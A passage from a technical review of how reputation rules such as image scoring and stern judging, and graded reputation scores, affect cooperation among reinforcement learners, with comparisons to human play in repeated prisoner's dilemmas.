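| Defected against a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

A good reputation is valuable if others are discriminators, which cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Suppose that cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and that each partner sees an agent's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now. Its next partner then withholds b with probability q, so at discount factor δ the expected loss is δqb. Geng and colleagues show that under image scoring, Q-learners can sustain cooperation with good partners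 if

δq > c/b.

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the benefit is three times the cost. At δ = 0.9, partners must therefore see an agent's reputation at least 37% of the time.

Geng and colleagues derived this condition on the assumption that agents always defect against bad partners, and in their simulation the agents learned only how to treat good ones. The assumption matters because image scoring also rewards cooperation with bad partners. The agent gives up c and gains a good reputation worth δqb, so whenever the condition holds, it does better by cooperating with bad partners than by punishing them. But if nobody punishes, agents have no reason to keep a good reputation. Tit-for-tat fails as an equilibrium for a similar reason.

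Stern judging removes this conflict. An agent that defects against a bad partner avoids the cost of cooperating and earns a good reputation, while one that cooperates with a bad partner earns a bad reputation. Stern judging is one of the rules in the "leading eight", eight pairs of a rule and a strategy that can sustain cooperation. Geng and colleagues prove that all eight are stable for Q-learners if everyone can see reputations and δ exceeds c/b. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight.

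### Why Q-learners defected under stern judging

An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, paired ten Q-learners at random for 200 games per episode. A central authority applied the stern judging rule, with one error per thousand judgements. When the benefit of cooperating was five times its cost, the agents cooperated barely more than under a rule that labels everyone bad. At ten times the cost, they still cooperated only about 40% of the time. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful members of the population, predict 70 to 75% cooperation when the benefit is only five times the cost.

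Stern judging makes cooperation an equilibrium, but defection remains one. If no agent's behaviour depends on reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit. This is nearly true of agents that start with random policies, so they first learn to defect, as pairs with memory do.

Even when others respond to reputations, an agent may struggle to learn what its reputation is worth. Its action affects how others judge it, their judgement affects how later partners treat it, and its payoff changes only after that. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call this the influence attribution problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. In their experiments, agents trained with standard learning methods often ended up taking the same action towards every partner, regardless of reputation.

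The information given to the agents may have made this problem worse. Anastassacos and colleagues write that a Q-learner's state was its partner's reputation. Q-learning credits an action with future payoffs through the value of the next state. If that state contains only the next partner's reputation, it doesn't show whether the agent has just earned a good or bad reputation itself, so the update cannot credit cooperation with the better treatment that a good reputation brings.

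In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) let agents see their own reputation as well as their partner's. In preliminary results, populations of 500 Q-learners reached cooperation under stern judging and simple standing but collapsed into defection under image scoring and shunning. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents had become discriminators, the rest of the population quickly followed. This shift took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing.

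Populations were also more likely to reach this tipping point when agents learned from random samples instead of averages, and when they effectively learned faster about actions they took more often. Chiva Gil concludes that the earlier findings were too pessimistic about reputation systems. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the added information, since the learning algorithms and population sizes also differed.

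Lin and colleagues address the attribution problem with a learner that models how each of the other agents acts and judges. It uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own policy would alter its reputation and later payoffs. In a population with two fixed opponents, the learner earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. This fell to 79% when each pair met only once per episode, so that the learner could gain only through its reputation. Only one agent was learning in these tests, so they don't show whether a whole population of such learners would cooperate.

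### Fixed agents and an added reward

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two ways to move Q-learners out of defection. In the first, they added fixed agents that always acted as discriminators. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, cooperation jumped once the fixed agents made up about 20% of the population, and most learners became discriminators too. The required share was the same in larger populations. The fixed agents reduced what a defector could earn and made a good reputation valuable from the start.

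In the second, they changed each agent's reward to a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself, which they call introspection. An agent that treats all partners alike then gets a higher reward from cooperating than from defecting if the weight on the copy exceeds c/b, which is 1/5 in this game. The change can therefore remove the dilemma from the agents' reward, as well as help them discover the value of a reputation.

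Even so, introspection alone brought cooperation to 75% at most. The remaining difficulty was agreeing on what the labels mean. Stern judging works equally well with the labels reversed. If everyone cooperates with bad partners and defects against good ones, the rule labels everyone bad, and everyone cooperates. But when some agents follow this convention and others the usual one, the two groups defect against each other. Fixed discriminators settle which convention the agents use. With introspection, only a 5% share of them was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

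Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central authority. After each game, a randomly chosen agent judged both players, learning how to judge from the payoffs of its own later games. Without help, the population learned to defect. Cooperation among the learners reached only 30% even when half the population consisted of fixed discriminators.

With introspection added, cooperation reached 80%, and agents settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time. The fixed agents probably helped keep image scoring workable, since they continued to punish bad partners even when doing so lowered their own reputation.

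### Rules that favour one group

Even an effective rule can distribute the benefits of cooperation unequally. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Each agent saw its partner's reputation and whether they were both in the same group. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

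Stern judging supported high levels of both cooperation and fairness. When the authority used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, some populations still became cooperative and fair, but in many others only the majority benefited from cooperation.

Group sizes help explain why. With random pairing, a minority agent meets someone from the other group in 45 of 49 games on average, while a majority agent does so in 5 of 49. A poor rule for judging games between groups therefore affects almost all of a minority agent's games, but only about a tenth of a majority agent's.

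These learners cooperated more readily than those in the 2021 experiment, partly because their update made attribution easier. An agent that received a benefit credited it to its own last action in the same kind of situation. The benefit of cooperation was also high, at ten times the cost.

### When observers disagree

If each agent makes its own judgements, one agent can have a good reputation with some observers and a bad one with others. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analysed a large population of discriminators that all use the same rule and all see every action. In this model, observers disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes, independently of each other.

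Under stern judging, these mistakes spread. An observer that wrongly considers a partner bad will also condemn anyone who cooperates with it. Suppose that a share ½ + x of observers considers the partner good, and each observer makes a mistake with probability e. According to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equations, the average share that then considers the agent good is

½ + (1 − 2e)x if the agent cooperates, and ½ − (1 − 2e)x if it defects.

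Either way, opinions of the agent are more evenly divided than opinions of the partner were. If e is 10%, unanimous agreement becomes a 90–10 split after one judgement. After a chain of ten judgements, each based on opinions of the previous agent, the split is about 55–45. In the long run, a reputation contains almost no information about what the agent did, and discriminators cooperate about half the time.

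A public reputation prevents this chain of disagreements because all agents share the same mistakes. Suppose agents choose the wrong action 10% of the time and the authority makes a mistake in 10% of judgements. A discriminator then earns a good reputation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Image scoring avoids the chain even when judgements are private, because observers look only at the action. On average, 90% of them approve of an agent that has just cooperated. Under stern judging, observers use more information, which lets them recognise justified punishment but also makes their private judgements diverge.

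Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's agents never change their strategy, so the model shows how reliable reputations are, but not what learners would do with them.

### Agents that learn how to judge

Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2) trains agents both to act and to judge one another. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a lattice, where each played the dilemma with its four neighbours. Agents used one neural network to choose whether to cooperate and another to score each neighbour. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, was a running average of the scores it received.

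The training reward depends on reputation directly. An agent with reputation P learns from

reward = [β + (1 − β)P] × own payoff.

The weight β sets how much of the payoff counts regardless of reputation. At β = 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns as if it had received only 60% of its payoff. In a game where mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 1.33, and cooperating with a defector −0.33, exploitation counts as only 0.8 for this agent. A cooperator with a reputation of 1 keeps the full 1 point from mutual cooperation.

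Once neighbours judge accurately, agents therefore prefer to cooperate with cooperators even if nobody retaliates, but they still do better by defecting against defectors. The reward has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, which helps explain why cooperation grew in clusters.

The judging network learns from what happens after neighbours have adjusted to its scores. Its reward compares an agent's payoff from each neighbour with the average over all neighbours. As printed, the formula sums these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them one neighbour at a time. The training objective also penalises disagreement with other agents' scores. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a small weight. At the highest temptation in that comparison, agents cooperated least when agreement and payoffs had equal weight.

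The table shows how strongly cooperation depends on the share of the reward tied to reputation, 1 − β. In the last column, fixed image scoring replaces learned judgements, and the reward is probably the same as in the 40% column.

| Payoff from exploiting a cooperator | LR2, 30% tied to reputation | LR2, 40% | LR2, 50% | Fixed image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 15% | 82% | 98% | 80% |
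| 1.33 | 4% | 55% | 98% | 53% |
| 1.35 | 0% | 33% | 98% | 28% |
| 1.37 | 0% | 15% | 92% | 11% |

In Ren and colleagues' figures, LR2 did not consistently outperform the fixed rules, although they write that it did. With 40% of the reward tied to reputation, its lead over image scoring was at most five percentage points, far less than the effect of changing β. Fixed simple standing did better than LR2 at the two highest temptations, with 42% and 37% cooperation against 33% and 15%. Agents can evidently learn to judge about as well as image scoring does, but most of the cooperation seems to come from the reward. In a separate test, agents that could see reputations but learned only from their payoffs reached 95% cooperation in a mild dilemma and 0% in a harder one, where LR2 reached 98%. Fixed stern judging produced no cooperation on the lattice at any of the four payoffs in the table.

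LR2 also needs nearly all agents to take part. With an exploitation payoff of 1.30 and β at 0.6, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation in their reward, and to 0% when three tenths did. Cooperation also nearly disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. When Lin and colleagues trained a single LR2 learner against fixed opponents, it learned to almost never cooperate, whatever its partner's reputation.

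The rules that agents learn for judging each other may not resemble any familiar ones. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents learned both to assign reputations and to respond to them. They cooperated with partners whose reputation was high enough, but they learned to lower a partner's reputation by about 1 for cooperating and raise it by the same amount for defecting. When the agents formed a network with a few well-connected hubs, a hub and an agent at the edge developed different rules. A high score in such a population therefore may not indicate past cooperation, and two agents may not use scores in the same way.

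## How finely conduct is recorded and judged

A reputation can be a single good-or-bad label or, as in LR2, a number that moves a little after each judgement. A finer scale lets agents answer a small fault with a small penalty, but how moderately they behave often depends more on how their responses vary with reputation than on how fine the scale is.

### Actions, records and responses

Feedback granularity can refer to how finely a system divides an agent's actions, its record of a partner, or its response to that record. An agent may choose between two actions or among many degrees of cooperation. Its record may hold one past action, a count of past actions, or the full sequence. Its response may be yes-or-no or graded. A designer can make any of these finer without changing the others.

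Suppose a partner has cooperated in 7 of the last 10 rounds, defecting in rounds 3, 6 and 10. The table shows how likely an agent is to cooperate with the partner under four rules, and how that likelihood would change if the partner had also cooperated in round 3.

| Rule | After 7 of 10 | After 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last action | 0% | 0% |
| Cooperate in proportion to the count | 70% | 80% |
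| Cooperate if the count is at least 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperate if the count is at least 8 | 0% | 100% |

The rules that use a count are all based on the same record, but they lead to very different treatment of the same partner. A threshold reduces the eleven possible counts to two responses, so behaviour is all-or-nothing even when the record is fine-grained.

Two agents can also reach the extremes under a graded response. Suppose both agents have the record above and cooperate in proportion to the other's count. Each new action is then a random copy of one of the partner's last ten. The counts drift until both records contain only cooperation or only defection, and then stop changing. The pair has about a 65% probability of ending in full cooperation and otherwise ends in full defection, so runs can diverge under this graded rule. The probability is below 70% because the last action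 was a defection, and recent actions stay in the record longer.

### Why graded actions can still go to an extreme

In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, an agent chooses a degree of cooperation x between 0 and 1, and its partner chooses y. Nakamura (2026), in *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games*, defines the agent's payoff as a weighted average of the four standard payoffs:

payoff = R · xy + S · x(1 − y) + T · (1 − x)y + P · (1 − x)(1 − y)

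With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to 1 − x + 3y. Raising x by 0.1 always lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, so if only this round matters, the agent does best by choosing x = 0. Allowing intermediate levels doesn't change this, because a payoff that is linear in x changes at the same rate from 0 to 1, so the best choice lies at one end unless that rate is zero. With Nakamura's own payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff more when the partner cooperates more, but the payoff is still linear in x and the best choice is still 0.

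The partner's later response can change this. Suppose the partner's next action, f(x), depends only on the agent's last action, x. Choosing x then adds 3δ · f(x) − x to the agent's total payoff. The table gives the best choice of x for several responses when the discount factor δ is 0.9.

| Partner's next action | Agent's best x |
|---|---|
| The same whatever the agent does | 0 |
| A quarter of x | 0 |
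| Equal to x | 1 |
| Full cooperation if x is at least 0.6, otherwise defection | 0.6 |
| Half the square root of x | 0.46 |

If an agent's partner responds in proportion to the agent's level of cooperation, x, the agent's total payoff is still linear in x, which pushes the agent to an extreme. If the partner instead makes an all-or-nothing decision based on whether x passes a threshold, the agent cooperates just enough to pass it. All-or-nothing decisions by one agent can therefore cause moderate behaviour in the other.

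Similar reasoning applies to reputations. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, analyse a population in which one randomly chosen agent observes each game. Different agents' opinions of the same agent are then statistically independent, and an agent's payoff is linear in how often it cooperates. Let g be how much cooperating, rather than defecting, raises the chance that others later cooperate with the agent. The agent does best by always cooperating if b · g is greater than the cost c, and by always defecting if it is less.

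Suppose the other agents are discriminators, 2% of judgements are mistaken, and cooperation has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Under image scoring, g is 0.96 and always cooperating is best. Under stern judging, each agent considers half of the others bad, so cooperating is as likely to harm a reputation as to improve it. This makes g 0, and always defecting is best. An agent gains nothing in either case by treating good and bad partners differently, because it cannot infer the observer's opinion of a partner from its own.

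Murase and Hilbe extend this conclusion to reputations with more than two levels. Finer scores therefore can't make conditional cooperation stable unless agents' opinions are correlated, for example because they watch the same games or share gossip.

### How much each remembered defection must cost

An agent that forgives too much invites exploitation. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, calculate the limit for counting strategies, which respond to how often a partner cooperated in the last n rounds but ignore the order. In their model, encounters have no end and players don't discount later rounds. A counting strategy sustains full cooperation as an equilibrium if it always cooperates after n cooperative rounds and, after k defections, cooperates with a probability of at most

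1 − (k/n) · (c/b).

Each remembered defection thus lowers the limit by c/(nb). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the limits are as follows.

| Defections in memory | n = 1 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 2 | – | 7/9 |
| 3 | – | 2/3 |

The limit comes from the effect of a single defection, which saves the defector 1 point. With n = 3, the defection stays in the partner's memory for three rounds. In each round, it lowers the defector's chance of receiving 3 points by 1/9, an average loss of 1/3 of a point. The total loss is 1 point, so the defector gains nothing. With n = 1, the whole loss falls in the next round. A player that always defects also gains nothing, because it receives 3 points two thirds of the time, for an average of 2, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation.

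Lenient thresholds exceed the limit on an agent's probability of cooperating. When the partner has defected in 3 of 10 rounds, the limit is 90%, but an agent that cooperates whenever it counts at least 5 cooperative rounds by its partner is certain to cooperate. Its partner could defect in every second round without ever losing that cooperation. A strict threshold, under which the agent defects if it remembers any defection, stays within the limit. However, when two such agents remember at least two rounds, a single mistake permanently ends their cooperation.

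A graded response at the limit avoids both problems, and its total effect doesn't depend on n, the number of rounds counted. One mistaken defection directly causes an average of n × c/(nb) = c/b further defections. With a benefit (b) of 3 and a cost (c) of 1, each defection causes a third of another on average, so a mistake results in 1.5 defections in all, including itself.

This may help explain what Glynatsi and colleagues found when strategies spread through a population by imitation. Extending memory from one round to three had almost no effect on cooperation among counting strategies, but it raised cooperation among strategies that also used the order of the partner's actions. With two rounds of memory, a strategy that uses order can always cooperate with a partner that defected and then returned to cooperation, and cooperate two thirds of the time with one that has just defected for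 the first time. A counting strategy has to treat these two partners alike, and can cooperate with either at most five sixths of the time.

Remembering the order is more expensive for a learner. Ten rounds of a partner's actions give 11 possible counts but 1,024 possible sequences.

### Scores that absorb mistakes

When reputations are either good or bad, one mistaken observation can ruin an agent's standing. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces these two labels with a score between −R and R. Each agent keeps a private score for every other agent, adding 1 after an action it judges good and subtracting 1 after one it judges bad. When deciding how to act, it still treats others as either good or bad, and a score of at least 0 counts as good.

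The table shows how extra levels protect an agent that always cooperates with good partners when observers misperceive 5% of actions. The error rates come from treating the score as a random walk between its two limits and assuming that observers consider all the agent's partners good.

| Possible scores | How often an observer wrongly considers the agent bad | Observed defections that turn the highest score bad |
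|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 3 |
| 11 | 0.000002% | 6 |

Adding a third level removes most of the errors. Further levels improve accuracy less and make observers slower to respond to a partner that has started to defect.

Schmid and colleagues tested the scores in a population of 50 agents that imitated successful strategies. The agents could always cooperate, always defect, or follow one of the leading eight. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, and each agent observed 90% of the others' actions. With eleven scores, three of the leading eight produced cooperation rates of almost 90% when agents misperceived 5% of actions, and around 85% when they misperceived 10%. A fourth rule also did much better than with binary labels, though it was less stable. Because most agents saw the same actions, their opinions were correlated, so Murase and Hilbe's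 result for independent opinions does not apply.

All four successful rules produced the most cooperation with an intermediate number of scores. Schmid and colleagues suggest that a wide range of scores protects good reputations but also makes mistakes that favour defectors harder to correct. For one of the rules, consistent standing, the share of the population over time was 89% with two scores but only 46% with three.

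Finer scores did not help the other four rules, which include stern judging and simple standing. Under these rules, a bad agent improves its reputation by defecting against another bad agent, so defectors can raise each other's reputations.

These results are hard to apply to learning agents, partly because adding scores to the model also lengthens memory. With two scores, each observation replaces the one before, while with eleven, older observations continue to matter. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of having more scores from the benefit of using more observations.

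Second, none of the three available strategies lets an agent exploit the tolerance of a wide scale. Suppose one agent cooperates in a random three quarters of its games while everyone else follows one of the successful rules. The same random-walk calculation gives the results below. The payoff covers one game as the donor, who decides whether to cooperate, and one as the recipient.

| Possible scores | How often observers consider the agent good | Its payoff | Payoff from always cooperating |
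|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.5% | 2.9 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 99.7% | 4.2 | 4.0 |

An agent that occasionally defects loses by doing so when conduct is recorded with binary labels, but gains when there are eleven possible scores. A learner that can vary how often it cooperates therefore has a reason to defect occasionally under the finer scoring, so the cooperation that Schmid and colleagues report might not survive among learning agents.

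### When small faults bring small penalties

Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, make actions, reputations and responses all continuous. They start from full cooperation and ask whether an agent gains by cooperating slightly less. In the simplest case, the answer depends on three quantities:

- u, how strongly an agent's action affects its new reputation
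- m, how much of its old reputation carries over
- s, how strongly others' cooperation depends on its reputation

Cooperation withstands small deviations if

b/c > (1 − m)/(u · s).

An agent that permanently lowers its cooperation by a small amount h gains c · h a round. Its reputation eventually falls by u · h/(1 − m), because part of each earlier drop carries over. Others then reduce their cooperation by s times that amount, and the agent loses b for each unit of cooperation they withdraw. The condition is that this loss exceeds the gain.

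If reputation is a running average that gives a weight of 0.2 to the latest action and 0.8 to the old reputation, the condition becomes b/c > 1/s. The weights cancel out because each action changes a slower average less but affects it for longer. They cancel only if players do not discount the future. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, s must be above 1/3, so if the response is a straight line, others cooperate less than two thirds of the time with an agent whose reputation is 0. This matches the limit for counting strategies after n defections.

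The response can also be too steep. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a small drop in everyone's reputation dies away under the running average if s is below 1. At s = 1, agents pass the full drop on to each other, like the two agents earlier that cooperated in proportion to each other's counts. Values of s between 1/3 and 1 therefore deter small defections and still let the population recover from mistakes.

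Stern judging still amplifies small drops in reputation when reputations are recorded on a continuous scale. When reputations slip slightly, agents cooperate slightly less, and observers lower their reputations further. Observers also disapprove of the cooperation that remains, because the partners no longer have perfect reputations. Together these two effects roughly double a small drop each time all reputations are updated.

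The number of actions observers see affects how quickly reputations settle, but not the condition for stability, because an observer that misses an action keeps its old opinion. The analysis covers only small deviations from full cooperation, and its agents do not learn. It is still relevant to policy-gradient learners, which also change their behaviour in small steps, because the condition indicates whether payoffs near full cooperation lead them back to it or further away.

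### Graded reputations that agents learn

COOPER, the method in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, uses reputations between −1 and 1. In a fully connected population of ten, agents learned to always cooperate with partners whose reputation was above −0.3 and always defect against partners below −0.6. Between these thresholds, their probability of cooperating rose steadily with the partner's reputation. Agents were also more likely to cooperate when their own reputation was higher.

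The graded part of the response may matter little, because one interaction changes a reputation by about 1. In a two-player example with simplified versions of the learned rules, both reputations start at 0, so both agents cooperate. The reputations then fall to −1, both agents defect, and the reputations return to 0. The agents keep alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and their reputations never enter the graded range. In a larger population, gossip between neighbours could produce intermediate values.

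An agent that cooperates loses 0.3 and gives its partner 0.5, so agents that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection each earn 0.2 in one round and 0 in the next. The paper describes this alternation as a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects in a cooperative round earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2. But this is only one possible deviation. Under the same rules, an agent that always defected would earn 0.5 at least every second round, more than twice what it would earn by alternating. The alternation is therefore not an equilibrium of the simplified game, although agents reached a similar pattern through learning.

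Agents' starting reputations also affected cooperation. In a network of ten agents with a few well-connected hubs, 73% of actions were cooperative when all reputations started at 0, compared with 56% when they started at −1, 48% when they started at random values, and 38% when they started at 1. The paper suggests that reputations starting at 1, the top of the scale, can only fall, which makes it harder for agents to tell good partners from bad ones.

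COOPER learners could also adapt to thresholds that other agents already used. In one test, a single learner joined a population of agents that defected unless a partner's reputation was above 0.5. Reputations started at 0 and rose by 0.25 for each cooperative act, so a partner relying only on direct experience would start to cooperate only after the learner had cooperated three times. The learner kept cooperating long enough to pass the threshold. Its partners then began to cooperate with it and, as their own reputations improved, with each other.

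### Why learners can ignore a continuous scale

In the game that Lin and colleagues use, every part of the interaction can be continuous. A donor contributes any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient sends a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor. These signals form the donor's reputation. Standard learning methods still often treated all partners alike, as described earlier. When TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, had to learn both how much to contribute and what signals to send, it learned to contribute almost nothing to any partner.

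The benefit of a contribution is hard to detect. Suppose that a donor's reputation is the average of its last ten signals, that each signal equals the contribution, and that partners contribute in proportion to reputation. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, contributing 0.1 more immediately lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1. Its reputation rises by only 0.01, which adds 0.03 to its payoff in each later game as a recipient while the signal remains in the average. Over about ten such games, it gains 0.3, three times what it lost. But a learner that relies on sampled payoffs has to detect increases of 0.03 among much larger differences between partners, while the initial loss is obvious at once. It can easily learn to contribute nothing, and it then has little experience of the payoffs that a good reputation brings.

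Lin and colleagues propose a learner that models the other agents and avoids this sampling problem by using a chain of derivatives called the reciprocity gradient. The learner multiplies how much the signal changes with the contribution, how much reputation changes with the signal, and how much a later partner's contribution changes with reputation. It then adds up these effects over all later games.

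This calculation works best when responses are smooth. If a partner uses a strict threshold, a small change in reputation usually does not affect its contribution, so the derivative is zero and the learner gets no guidance. Lin and colleagues used smooth versions of simple standing and stern judging for the fixed opponents. For games with only two actions, they replaced the learner's choice with a smooth approximation during training. The learner then also acquired reputation-dependent policies in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the method does not require graded actions.

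The standard methods reached the best payoff in populations where a constant policy was optimal. Their failures therefore reflect the difficulty of learning what a reputation is worth, which a finer scale does not remove.

The evidence about how granularity affects learners is indirect, because none of these experiments with learning agents changes only the number of reputation levels. Schmid and colleagues varied the number of scores, but their agents copied successful strategies instead of learning from their own payoffs. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the reputation step for Q-learners on a lattice, but reputation also determined those agents' rewards. A direct test would give the same learners 2, 3, 5 or 11 reputation levels without changing their rewards or the number of past actions used to calculate each reputation.

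## Which assumptions from human experiments fail for reinforcement learners

People cooperate more when future rounds matter more, when others can see what they do, and when they can choose their partners. Reinforcement learners may not respond the same way, even with the same incentives, because they act on the payoffs they have experienced so far. Those payoffs depend on how the learner started, how it explores and what its partner was doing at the time. The simulations described earlier support the idea that learners also cooperate more when they can choose their partners, but they had no human players to compare with. For the other two conditions, researchers have put people and algorithms into the same or similar games.

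### People and Q-learners in twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues make the most direct comparison. In their games, a player gets 25 for mutual defection, 50 for exploiting a cooperator and 12 for being exploited. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor δ is 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which makes twelve games. The grim trigger thresholds given earlier are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three values of R, so selfish players can sustain cooperation in every game except the one with R = 32 and δ = 0.5.

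The team recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the four games with the higher rewards and discount factors. The human data for the other eight games came from earlier experiments. Participants in the new sessions played up to 15 encounters, each with a partner drawn at random from a group of ten.

In the simulations, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners played each game, and each pair stayed together throughout training. In the baseline version, the learners remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15, and their exploration rate halved about every 1,300 rounds. In a second version, they explored for much longer, and the rate halved about every 67,000 rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves. The last column is calculated from the differences that Kasberger and colleagues report.

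| R (threshold for δ) | δ | People | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (0.72) | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.75 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| | 0.95 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 40 (0.40) | 0.5 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.75 | 60 | 0.4 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| | 0.95 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 48 (0.08) | 0.5 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| | 0.75 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| | 0.9 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
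| | 0.95 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

People cooperated more than the baseline learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The largest gap was at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated 60% of the time and the learners almost never did.

The 41-point gap at R = 40 and δ = 0.9 is not statistically significant, although an 8-point gap elsewhere is. This is probably because the pairs of Q-learners diverged. Their cooperation rates averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 45 points. The variance is 86% of what it would be if every pair cooperated either always or never. About four pairs in ten therefore cooperated more than the typical human group, and most of the others hardly cooperated at all. The significance test compares ranks, and with only six human groups it could not distinguish such divided runs from a human average of 80%.

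Human groups differed much less, with a standard deviation of 6 points. This is partly because each group's figure averages ten people over many encounters, so pairs that went to opposite extremes can cancel out.

### Same direction, different slope

Q-learners and people showed the same basic response to incentives. Both cooperated more as the reward and the discount factor rose, with one exception at R = 48, where both cooperated slightly less at δ = 0.95 than at 0.9.

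The same conditions also predict where cooperation appears. Grim trigger is risk-dominant if it earns more than always defecting when the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. It needs more patience to be risk-dominant than to be an equilibrium, and the risk-dominance thresholds are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three rewards. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, sorted 161 sessions of human experiments by these two conditions. The table compares their averages with simple averages over the twelve games. The two human columns draw partly on the same experiments.

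| Type of game | People, 161 sessions | People, twelve games | Baseline Q-learners, twelve games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is not an equilibrium | 10.5% | 8% | 0% |
| It is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant | 18.6% | 20% | 0% |
| It is risk-dominant | 53.6% | 67% | 33% |

For both people and Q-learners, the existence of a cooperative equilibrium predicts cooperation poorly, and risk dominance predicts it better. Experiments with people can therefore help a regulator rank markets by how much they favour collusion between pricing algorithms, but they are much less useful for predicting how often the algorithms will collude.

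More exploration made the algorithms respond more abruptly to incentives. It reduced or eliminated cooperation in most games but raised it above the human level at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. When the algorithms explored more and also remembered two rounds, they cooperated about 17% of the time at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, and almost 100% of the time when R rose to 48. The same increase in the reward raised people's cooperation rate only from 80% to 89%.

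Part of this pattern follows from which strategies pairs of Q-learners can learn to sustain. When they explored more, those that cooperated mostly played win-stay-lose-shift. By the condition given earlier, this strategy is not an equilibrium at R = 32 for any discount factor, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one at δ = 0.95. They report that 92% of the learners always defected at those values, but these learners had no win-stay-lose-shift equilibrium to learn. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in that game, but fixed pairs of Q-learners almost never learned it.

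### Cooperating only after mutual defection

People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. Kasberger and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by assuming that each player followed one of 25 candidate strategies, with occasional mistakes, and finding the shares that best fitted the observed moves. In the four games they ran themselves, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for an estimated 83% to 95% of players. Many of these variants were lenient, such as defecting only after the partner had defected twice in a row. At most 5% of people always defected, and practically none played win-stay-lose-shift.

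At R = 48 and δ of 0.9 or more, the most common strategy among baseline Q-learners was one the team had not seen documented, which they call win-shift-lose-shift. An agent that follows it cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. The table shows two encounters that start from mutual defection, with that agent's action listed first.

| Round | Both follow the rule | Partner always defects |
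|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | DD |
| 2 | CC | CD |
| 3 | DD | DD |
| 4 | CC | CD |
| Partner's average payoff at R = 48 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

Mutual defection leads both agents to cooperate, and mutual cooperation leads both to defect, so they alternate predictably and each cooperates exactly half of the time. If one agent makes a mistake, both defect in the next round and the cycle resumes. This 50% cooperation rate explains why the runs at R = 48 were less divided between extremes than those at R = 40. It also explains why cooperation fell when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, since the share of agents using the rule rose from 56% to 64%.

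The rule is never an equilibrium, because a partner that always defects does better against it. Its survival depends on how small that advantage is. After mutual defection, an agent can cooperate and get R or defect and get 50. Either way, both agents defect in the next round and are back in the same state, so defecting is better by exactly 50 − R. That is 18, 10 or 2 points for R = 32, 40 and 48. At δ = 0.95, the share of learners that used the rule was 2%, 9% and 64% respectively.

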